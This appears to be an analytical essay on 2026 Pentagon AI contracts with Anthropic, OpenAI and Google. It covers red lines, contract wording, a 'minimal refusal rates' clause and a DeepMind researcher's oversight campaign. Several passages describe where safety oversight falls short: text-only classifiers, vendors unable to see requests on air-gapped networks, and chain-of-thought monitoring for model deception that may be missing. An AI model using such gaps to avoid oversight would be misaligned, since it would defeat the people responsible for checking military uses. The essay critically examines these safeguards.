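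None of this affects the technical argument, which anyone can check. A classifier that reads only text has no access to facts the text leaves out. Amodei's motives matter more for his claim that Palantir meant to placate staff, because his word is the main evidence for it.

### How far Anthropic's staff tied its hands

At its maximum value, the contract would have brought Anthropic about $100 million a year, roughly 0.5% of its annualised revenue of $19 billion in early March. Anthropic told the court that the government's punitive measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. Financially, Anthropic had good reason to give in before the deadline.

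Reuters reported that Amodei could no longer back down without alienating employees and consumers. This is the best evidence that staff stopped Anthropic from agreeing, but it describes his position in March, after he had refused and after new customers had made Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. It explains why he couldn't easily reverse the decision, but is much weaker evidence of why he made it.

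Amodei had done much to commit himself before the deadline. In January he published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. An executive who takes such a position publicly will attract employees who agree, and lose them if he changes his mind. Anthropic told the court that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". People who joined for that purpose could hold the company to its red lines without organising a petition, because Amodei could predict how they would react.

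The staff's influence was also limited. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, and it was still exchanging drafts with the Pentagon on 4 March. Amodei seems to have been largely free to bargain as long as he kept the two restrictions he had made famous.

The memo suggests he thought staff opinion mattered a great deal. On one of the worst days in the company's history, he wrote 1,600 words to his employees explaining why the government disliked Anthropic and assuring them that it had "actually held our red lines with integrity". He was reassuring his own staff while accusing others of placating theirs, although he could point to a contract the company had just given up. Palantir was therefore partly right that Anthropic needed to keep its employees' support. But offering a classifier was a poor way to do that, because many of those employees build them and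 know what classifiers miss.

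## OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, 2026

On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon cut off Anthropic for insisting on two red lines. Fortune reported that at an all-hands meeting that day, just after President Trump's order against Anthropic, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the department would respect essentially the same limits if it used OpenAI's models. Within hours he had announced a deal to put the models on the military's classified networks. Many of his employees had just signed a letter backing Anthropic, and they had good reason to ask how OpenAI had secured in a day limits that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic for months.

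OpenAI responded in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a web page that includes a few paragraphs of the contract. It listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. It also claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use of AI, including Anthropic's.

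These red lines are unconditional, but the contract language printed beneath them is full of conditions.

### What the published terms rule out

OpenAI said it protected its red lines through the contract, the way it deploys the models, and its own staff. The published text doesn't specify who decides whether a breach has occurred, so the table lists whoever is in a position to judge.

| Part of the agreement | What it rules out | Who can judge a breach | Who could change it |
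|---|---|---|---|
| **"All lawful purposes"** | Illegal uses | The department's lawyers, unless a case reaches court | Congress, the courts and the president |
| **Weapons sentence** | Independently directing autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | The department, which interprets its own policy | The department, by rewriting the policy (OpenAI disputes this) |
| **Surveillance sentence** | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | The department, mostly in secret | Congress, the president and the department, each for its own rules |
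| **Cloud-only deployment** | Running the models on drones and other devices in the field | OpenAI, which would have to hand over the model | OpenAI and the department together |
| **Safety stack** | Whatever OpenAI sets it to block | OpenAI | OpenAI, by its own account |
| **Cleared OpenAI staff** | Nothing by themselves | Staff, for whatever they are allowed to see | Unknown |

The permission for "all lawful purposes" is nearly the same as the clause Anthropic had refused. OpenAI treats the sentences after it as limits. In *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten, anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law doubt that the later clauses automatically override the first, though an excerpt isn't enough to settle the question.

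The weapons sentence is much narrower than the matching red line. The department may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the sentence bans nothing where no such rule exists. Similarly, it bars the system from making other high-stakes decisions only if they already need a human's approval. The department has therefore promised OpenAI only that it will follow existing rules, though this gives OpenAI a complaint of its own if the department breaks them.

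The surveillance sentence has the same weakness. It requires the department to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, the department's own directives and Executive Order 12333, which covers intelligence work and which any president can amend. It also forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but this would presumably allow monitoring under some constraint, and data that anyone can buy may not count as private.

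### A directive the Pentagon can rewrite

According to Astral Codex Ten, Congress has passed no law specifically on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The agreement's sentence on weapons therefore depends on a Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023).

The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test the weapons under realistic conditions. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar panel must approve them again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles while an operator supervises.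 The directive doesn't cover cyber operations or systems that aren't weapons, so it may not apply to a model that only draws up a list of targets.

This procedure does not forbid weapons that fire by themselves. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the directive leaves unclear what an "appropriate" level of judgment is and who decides. Astral Codex Ten quotes the US government calling "appropriate" "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary between weapons and between functions of one weapon.

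The contract's wording makes this worse. The ban applies where policy requires "human control", but the directive mainly requires an appropriate level of human *judgment*. A government lawyer could argue that the directive never requires human control in the contract's sense, so the ban never takes effect.

Dario Amodei had objected to relying on this policy because the Secretary of War could change it by himself. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits on its models. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, made the same argument in public. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, responded that the department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants", and that the published language does not bind it to the current policy for ever (Kahn,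 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Bullock thought OpenAI had a better case on surveillance, where the contract seemed to hold the department to existing interpretations of existing law.

The contract's text supports Bullock on weapons. It cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date. A court might read the two sentences together, as OpenAI does. Even then, OpenAI would have preserved only the 2023 procedure, which lets three senior officials approve an autonomous weapon.

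On 5 June, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum giving Pete Hegseth 90 days to submit a new version of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum requires a review every year, the first fixed schedule the directive has had. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth raising concerns about any revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or reduce human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

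The rewrite may be modest. Horowitz, who had left government by then, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the Pentagon had already announced an update and that policy should adapt as technology changes. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version since. When it does, OpenAI and the department will have to decide which version the contract refers to.

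### The cloud, the safety stack and the people in the loop

OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the "edge", meaning on the device itself, and that its contract covers only the cloud. Astral Codex Ten answered that software in a data centre can steer a drone over a network, as a remote human pilot does. That is right, so OpenAI's stated confidence that its models "cannot" power such weapons is unjustified. But the cloud-only restriction does prevent the models from choosing targets for a drone that has lost its radio link, and many armies want drones that work without one.

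Cloud deployment also affects how much OpenAI can learn about the military's use of its models. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, but OpenAI says it will run and update its own classifiers and can "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". If the classifiers read only text, they will miss the same things as any other classifier. OpenAI has not disclosed what, if anything, they process besides text, or whether anyone outside the classified network receives their warnings.

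OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack. If that is true, it may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because OpenAI could block uses that the law allows. The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for wanting to restrict lawful uses, so it is surprising that it would let OpenAI do so by technical means. Astral Codex Ten reports that Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, suggested the company does have this power. It found it strange that OpenAI had neither emphasized the point more nor published the clause.

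NSPM-11 makes the power riskier to use. According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum calls for contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict the government's use of their AI. A commander could see a stricter classifier as degradation if it blocks their requests. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the administration would have to implement these demands contract by contract. Whether it has done so with OpenAI isn't public.

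The last protection is a group of OpenAI employees with security clearances. OpenAI promised that its engineers would help the government and that its safety researchers would be involved and "help improve systems over time". This is less than having a person "in the loop", which usually means someone whose approval a system needs before it acts. The expert consulted for Astral Codex Ten was very sceptical that the department would let these employees take a meaningful part in sensitive work. They could still make misuse more likely to become known, if they see enough of the work and can report misuse to someone at OpenAI who is able to act.

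OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms. But the company would have to learn of the breach and be willing to risk a dispute with a customer that had just blacklisted OpenAI's competitor.

### "Window dressing"

Some OpenAI researchers were unconvinced. Kahn reports that Leo Gao, who works on keeping powerful models aligned with human intentions, criticised the company on X for agreeing to "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing" to make it look as though further limits applied. He was largely right about the version of the contract then public, because its sentences on weapons and surveillance mostly repeated rules the department already had to follow.

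On Saturday evening, Altman took questions on X. He admitted the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good", but said he had been trying to calm the fight between the Pentagon and the AI industry. Kahn thought some of the executives' posts that weekend were aimed at OpenAI's employees. Barak argued that Anthropic's people had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", because a supplier always depends to some extent on how the department reads the terms. Mulligan said usage policies alone "are not a guarantee of anything".

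Both had a point, because Anthropic's red lines had no technical enforcement. But OpenAI was inconsistent in offering contract language as a reason for confidence while expecting little from it.

The executives had the most trouble with commercial data that agencies buy in bulk, such as phone locations. Barak said the department had not asked for help analysing such data on Americans and that the agreement "does not permit it". Mulligan said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. But she also said that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". These statements are consistent if buying data and analysing it with ChatGPT are separate acts, but the published contract did not clearly forbid either.

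*Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees and independent analysts also wanted outside lawyers to review the whole contract and share their analysis with those who were worried. This would have been more useful than further assurances, because readers can't tell from an excerpt chosen by one party whether another clause weakens it. OpenAI had said that government rules stopped it from publishing the full contract because it covers a classified system. But a lawyer with a security clearance could have read it in private and told staff, without quoting it, whether the contract upheld the red lines.

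There is no sign that OpenAI agreed to such a review, and it may have needed the Pentagon's consent to do so. Still, if the full text is as strong as OpenAI claims, a review would have helped the company a great deal and done it little harm.

### What the amendment gained

On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, Altman told staff in an internal post that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He had gone to Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the agreement. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* reported that the two sides had agreed on new language but had not yet signed it. OpenAI added the language to its web page that day.

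The first new clause bars "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the department "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios pointed out that the earlier text had named only private information, leaving location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers available.

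The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. Mulligan said this also covered the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has reportedly bought commercial data of this kind. OpenAI would have to sign a new agreement before any of these agencies could use its models, so staff could object before that work began if they heard about the negotiations. But the exclusion does not appear in the contract language OpenAI published.

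Bullock called the amendment "a significant improvement" on surveillance. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that the original wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered" and that the new wording addressed them, according to TechRadar. He added that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies. Barak and Mulligan had insisted that the first version already prevented this kind of surveillance, which would have made the amendment unnecessary.

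It is unclear how much of the change was due to staff. OpenAI's customers were angry too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) cites reports that removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent after the announcement. Axios attributed the new language to a widespread backlash and did not single out employees. But staff had helped identify a particular gap in the text, and the company narrowed it within a weekend, whereas the Maven protesters waited months for Google's AI principles.

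It is also unclear why the Pentagon accepted the limit. Days earlier, according to Amodei, it had asked Anthropic to delete a phrase about analysing bulk data. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and blamed Anthropic's "personal vendettas". Perhaps the department objected less to the limit than to Anthropic, or perhaps its lawyers thought the wording they gave OpenAI would restrict the department less.

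### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

Both new clauses depend on what the department intends. US intelligence agencies have long distinguished between intended and incidental collection. Astral Codex Ten explains that an agency that taps an undersea cable to find foreign terrorists may also collect the messages of millions of Americans. The agency regards those messages as "incidentally" obtained, keeps them, and can later search them for a particular person. Under the government's definitions, little of this counts as surveillance of Americans.

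Suppose a military command buys the location records of two million phones in an American city and asks the model to find anyone who has met members of a foreign militia. The model has to examine the movements of every phone. The department could say its purpose was foreign and it never set out to track Americans. If the model returned 40 American names, a follow-up question about one of them would look like deliberate tracking, but the model would already have searched the records of all two million phones.

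A court might reject that argument, since the second clause expressly covers purchased data and the purchase was deliberate. EFF was less hopeful because the new language opens with "consistent with applicable laws". It wrote that the government has read those laws loosely enough to permit mass surveillance, then fought to keep courts from ruling on it.

OpenAI would find it hard to prove intent, because the evidence would be in the orders an analyst received, which might never reach the model. It would have been much easier to check a rule about what the system does to the data, such as a ban on processing the records of more than a certain number of Americans without a court order.

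The amendment left weapons alone. Bullock noted that it "does not address autonomous weapons concerns, nor does it claim to".

### "You don't get to weigh in on that"

On Tuesday 3 March, Altman spoke to staff at an all-hands meeting, their first chance to question him together since the deal. NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* cites a person familiar with the meeting as saying that he told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the department would listen to OpenAI's expertise on where the technology was suitable, but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas.

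For example, Altman said employees might think that "the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela invasion was bad", but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* reports that he also warned that Elon Musk's company xAI might tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want".

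Altman's remark is consistent with the red lines. A supplier can prohibit a type of use for its model and still have no vote on which country to attack, and few of the staff's public complaints had asked for one. But the remark does reduce what anyone should expect from OpenAI's cleared employees. They can warn the department that the model is unreliable at identifying vehicles, but the department doesn't want to hear whether they think a strike is wrong.

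Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led robotics and consumer hardware at OpenAI for 16 months, resigned that Saturday. The Next Web quotes her saying that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She called the issue "a governance concern first and foremost" and said that she respected Altman and the team.

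Altman had already admitted to rushing, so he largely shared Kalinowski's complaint about the process. She left five days after the amendment, and her other objections were to surveillance and autonomous weapons, the second of which the amendment had not addressed. OpenAI responded that the agreement made its red lines clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". The contract language it had published on weapons stops short of a complete ban on autonomous ones. No further change to the contract was made public, so her departure seems to have achieved less than the criticism of the weekend before.

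### "Minimal refusal rates"

More of the contract came out in September 2026, when a freedom-of-information lawsuit forced the government to release over 400 pages on its deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes a document dated 27 February under which OpenAI's engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run American wars. This confirms that OpenAI would place people close to the military's work, but their task is to help government employees set up and use the system, not to act as inspectors.

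The same document has a section headed "System Oversight", which could contain the powers OpenAI claims, but the government blacked out all of it. The released papers on Google and xAI have no such section. The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI won better terms.

The most damaging passage is in another version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that this version lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among its required deliverables and defines them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI had told the public that it would not supply models with the "guardrails off", and had criticised other laboratories for weakening theirs.

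OpenAI denied ever agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the signed contract did not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's handling of the papers makes these denials hard to assess. The Intercept asked only for final, executed contracts, and no page it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told reporters to disregard that confirmation. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested there had been "some stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.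 Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

The correct version does not seem to have appeared since. A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day, but not which wording. The update of 27 February has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. Publishing that paragraph would show whether the phrase is still there. The Intercept has its own dispute with OpenAI, which it sued in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, but the documents and the lawyer's first confirmation came from the government.

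Even if OpenAI had accepted the clause, its meaning would be open to argument. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". It could also mean only that the model should refuse less often than the public version of ChatGPT, which refuses to rank targets for an airstrike. A military customer that has lawfully bought a planning tool would naturally want fewer such refusals. OpenAI could train the model to refuse rarely and use separate classifiers to enforce the red lines, but enforcement would then depend almost entirely on those classifiers.

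### Safeguard, reassurance or unknown

The cloud-only rule is a safeguard, though a smaller one than OpenAI claimed. It keeps the models off weapons that must work without a connection, and it lets OpenAI update or tighten its protections after the sale. The amendment's ban on deliberate surveillance with purchased data also helps, because it gives the department's lawyers a reason to stop a project that the first version might have allowed, but the ban is hard to enforce because it requires proof of intent. Excluding the intelligence agencies would probably reduce the risk more, since they are the most likely to want such surveillance, but that exclusion depends on an affirmation, and no outsider has seen how the contract words it.

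The sentence on weapons is mostly reassurance, because the department could comply with its published wording and still use the model to direct a weapon without human authorisation if the department's own policy allowed this. OpenAI's claims that neither forbidden use can happen are also reassurance, because none of the measures behind them can guarantee that.

Outsiders can't yet judge the safety stack or the cleared staff. They might be the strongest protections in the agreement or nearly useless, depending on what OpenAI can see, what it may block and what happens when the department objects. In September Evans said that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines, but the company has not published figures on how often this happens or described a case. OpenAI could start by publishing the clause that gives it control of the safety stack, which would reveal nothing about military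 operations.

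## Google's classified Gemini contract, 2026

In April 2026 Google followed OpenAI in agreeing to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Google reportedly kept less control than OpenAI did. Its staff could also cite more past promises against such work than OpenAI's staff could. DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, had been making such promises since 2014.

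### What DeepMind had promised

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the sale agreement reportedly barred Google from using any technology "coming out of DeepMind" for "military or intelligence purposes". In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner (2026) attributes this wording to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent the spring of 2026 trying to stop the classified Gemini contract and left on 9 June.

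Hassabis later tried to put DeepMind under a partly independent board, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), quotes what Hassabis told a biographer about this. Hassabis said he had first wanted safety guarantees that were "trustless", meaning they would hold whoever was in charge. He then decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety issue came up. He had also come to doubt that a board would "do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

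In 2018 DeepMind also signed a public pledge from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Signatories promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to "support" anyone else in doing so. More than 5,000 people signed, including Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, DeepMind's Raia Hadsell, and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist.

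The word "support" made this pledge broader than Google's AI principles of the same year, which covered only what Google itself would design or deploy. But the pledge didn't mention intelligence work, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether a signatory had broken it.

In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the laboratory, signed a letter asking its leaders to end military access to DeepMind's technology and set up a new body to prevent such access in future. TIME magazine reported the letter that August and quoted a staff member who said they had received no meaningful response. Nine months after the letter, Google removed its published bans on weapons and surveillance.

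### A campaign aimed at one man

Turner's campaign began with immigration enforcement. After federal officers shot and killed two people in January 2026, he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the Department of Homeland Security. He emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, asking them to stop the sales. He says none of them replied. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in late February, he turned to Google's own negotiations over classified work.

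Turner thought Google had learned to withstand petitions, sit-ins and even mass resignations by ordinary engineers, but could not do without a few researchers who were very hard to replace. He settled on Dean, Google's thirtieth employee and a co-leader of the Gemini project, who had signed the 2018 pledge and publicly criticised the January killings. Turner also preferred to rely on one person because, if several senior people threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer some of them large bonuses to stay, and the rest would then doubt that their own departure could change anything.

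On 26 February Turner urged colleagues in a DeepMind discussion channel to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 people reacted with a heart, and he wrote to them privately to ask them to sign a petition to Dean. Within a day or two he had about 250 signatures. The petition asked Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed the signatories' red lines, according to the New York Times, which Turner quotes.

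The petition opposed only the surveillance of Americans, though a footnote said that many signatories objected to warrantless surveillance of anyone. They had narrowed the request to improve its chances. Turner now regrets this, because they gave up part of what they wanted before bargaining began.

Dean took a public risk in March when he signed the court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner says he recruited Dean and was responsible for eight of the 18 signatures from DeepMind. Turner also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief on the company's behalf, arguing that the government could otherwise use the same threat against Google in any later negotiation. Microsoft filed one, but Google did not.

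The brief seems to have worried the Pentagon more than it worried Google. On 18 March the New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the staff signatures had added to their concern. A former official said that some in the administration feared the company might "bow out again". Turner reasonably takes some credit for this hesitation. But the hesitation may also have hurt his cause, by giving the Pentagon good reason to demand a contract that gave Google no veto.

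Turner also looked for help outside Google. At a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to speak up. From the stage, Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" and said the association would probably poll its members on a statement. By Turner's account, the association never held the poll or issued a statement. Its director first said it needed more time, and later that a statement was unnecessary because Anthropic had made its own.

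### The framework

Turner took holiday to write a 25-page proposal that Dean could put to Pichai, and later published a version for any AI company as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It has two main rules. The first requires a person with enough time and information to make an independent judgment about each use of force against a target. The second bars anyone from using the AI to draw up profiles or risk scores of individuals from bulk data unless there is already a specific reason to investigate them. The second rule also covers data that an agency buys, a practice at the centre of Anthropic's dispute.

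A seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, would check contracts against these rules. Four members would come from AI research, two from the teams that sell to or work with government, and one from outside AI research and engineering, such as an expert in the law of war. The body would have ten business days to examine a sensitive contract before the company signed it. The published text lets the body take another ten business days if it issues a written hold, although Turner's essay describes delays as capped at ten days.

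The body could not block a contract. If it found a breach, the chief scientist or chief executive could still go ahead by giving written reasons. But all AI staff would receive a yearly report of how many times leaders had overruled the body, and engineers assigned to a project could ask whether it complied. If they learned that leaders had overruled a finding against the project, they could refuse to keep working on it. The company could dissolve the body only after giving staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

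Turner designed all this so that Google couldn't abandon its promises as quietly as it had in 2025. Pichai could still have signed the Pentagon's contract under these rules, but some of his engineers could have found out officially that it broke them. Turner learned of the actual contract at 11:45 pm from a group chat on Signal, and says Google never announced it internally.

The framework would have been much harder for the Pentagon to accept than the term "advisory committee" suggests. On networks the company can't monitor, it permits only models built for one harmless task, such as translation, and requires the company to remove, as far as possible, any ability to select targets or profile people. A general-purpose Gemini on a closed network would break this rule. Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused, and wanted Google to walk away from the deal. He hoped that Google might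 have formed a common front with Anthropic and OpenAI if it had shown its independence earlier, but OpenAI had signed its own agreement before he finished writing.

Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess the proposal. One of them sent him to more junior colleagues, who he says were enthusiastic but would need months to give him an answer. He pressed the senior staff for a decision and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He was still waiting when news of the contract broke on 27 April.

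### How much rests on Turner's word

Turner warns readers about his descriptions of private conversations: "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly." His account is the only public evidence for what Hassabis told him, how the policy staff responded and the praise he says legal experts gave the framework. It is also the only public evidence that senior managers spent March assuring him that Google's leaders would never sign an "all lawful use" deal. If the managers did say this, they were proved wrong within weeks, though they may have believed it.

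Other parts of his account have independent support. The New York Times reported the petition and the Pentagon's doubts, the brief is a court document, and the framework is public.

Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because otherwise the contract would have contained at least some binding limits. But the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on such limits, so Dean could have made the threat and failed if Pichai feared the government more than losing his chief scientist.

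Dean left Google in August to found a start-up with three colleagues. He said they wanted the fun and freedom of a new company, and that Pichai had held several meetings to try to keep them. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects Dean's decision with the Pentagon. Pichai's efforts suggest that Turner was right about how much Google valued Dean.

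### The terms of the contract

Google already had a $200 million contract that put Gemini on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, and the new agreement amended it to cover classified work, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). The Information, which broke the story, reported that the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose".

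Google has not confirmed the terms, and The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that this phrase came from a single anonymous source. But *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that a source also confirmed "all lawful use" to Axios. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, later said publicly that Google and seven other companies supported the department "for all lawful use cases".

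Three other reported terms matter most to the staff's objections:

- Google and the Pentagon agree that Gemini is not meant, and "should not be used", for mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

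Contract lawyers usually write "shall not" or "may not" to forbid something. "Should not" reads more like advice, and legal experts told Nolan that the sentence places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. It is also unclear whether the words about human oversight apply only to weapons or also to surveillance. If they apply to both, the parties haven't even agreed that mass surveillance is wrong when a human supervises it.

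Together, the three terms leave Google with almost no way to stop a lawful use it dislikes. Suppose a military command buys the location records of everyone in an American city and asks Gemini to pick out people who attended a protest. If the department's lawyers consider this legal, the words "should not" don't prevent it. If one of Google's filters blocks the request, the department can ask Google to change the filter. And if Google's executives object, the company has already agreed that it cannot veto the project.

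The Pentagon had legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals from Gemini, as it did with OpenAI's models. Google could have agreed to relax particular refusals while keeping the right to leave others in place, but the reported terms don't give it that right.

Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had also analysed OpenAI's agreement, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to have won "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and that Google had not. He read Google's terms as requiring it to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. He had seen no such requirement in OpenAI's published terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

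| | Google, as reported | OpenAI, as published | Turner's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted uses** | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful purposes | Uses that meet the company's two rules |
| **Surveillance of Americans** | "Should not" happen | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | No profiling from bulk data; a judge must approve analysis of an individual |
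| **Autonomous weapons** | "Should not" happen without appropriate human oversight | No independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control | A person judges each use of force |
| **Control of filters** | Google adjusts them on request | OpenAI claims full discretion | The company, with the review body's approval for any weakening of monitoring |

Google's wording is better than OpenAI's in one respect. It mentions target selection, while OpenAI's sentence on weapons covers only directing them, and only where a rule requires human control. If Google's sentence were binding, it might restrict the Pentagon more than OpenAI's.

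Bullock cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract may undermine its assurances. The clause that gives OpenAI control over its own safety stack, its biggest apparent advantage, is also unpublished.

### "API access"

A Google spokesperson defended the deal partly in technical terms, telling the Washington Examiner that "providing API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure" was a responsible way to support national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). Turner says management often reassured staff in the same terms.

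An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. When an ordinary business uses Gemini through an API, its software sends a question over the internet to Google's data centre, where the model runs and returns an answer. Google can scan the request, keep a record of it and cut off a customer who breaks its rules. An engineer who hears "API access" is likely to picture this arrangement.

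On a classified network, the requests probably never reach Google. Turner says his guess is that Google installs servers inside a secure government computing centre, and military software sends its requests to them. This would still be API access, but Google's staff couldn't see the requests. He points out that security rules require classified systems to be isolated from commercial clouds. The Next Web also describes the networks as air-gapped, or cut off from outside systems.

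Google's statement doesn't contradict him, because "Google infrastructure" could mean machines that Google built in a locked government building. Google could settle the matter by explaining whether any of its employees can see how the military uses Gemini, or whether it can switch the service off. Neither answer would require it to disclose any requests.

API access may still provide some protection, because a customer who can only send questions to a model can't train away its refusals, as one who held its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) could. But this protection matters less because Google also agreed to adjust its filters on request.

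Turner also worries that, whatever the Pentagon's intentions, nobody with the right training may be reading Gemini's chain of thought on a closed network inside a military data centre. The model could be close to weapons and senior decision-makers there. AI companies look for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, and he expects any serious safety argument for Gemini to depend heavily on such monitoring. He hopes the military will develop the expertise to do it itself.

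### The drone contest

On the day Google amended its contract, Bloomberg revealed that the company had dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let people command swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google's proposal was among those that succeeded, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, the company told the government that it was withdrawing.

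Records that Bloomberg saw referred to an internal ethics review before the withdrawal. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A company might well prefer an uncontroversial excuse, since the Pentagon was already pressing its suppliers to accept every lawful use.

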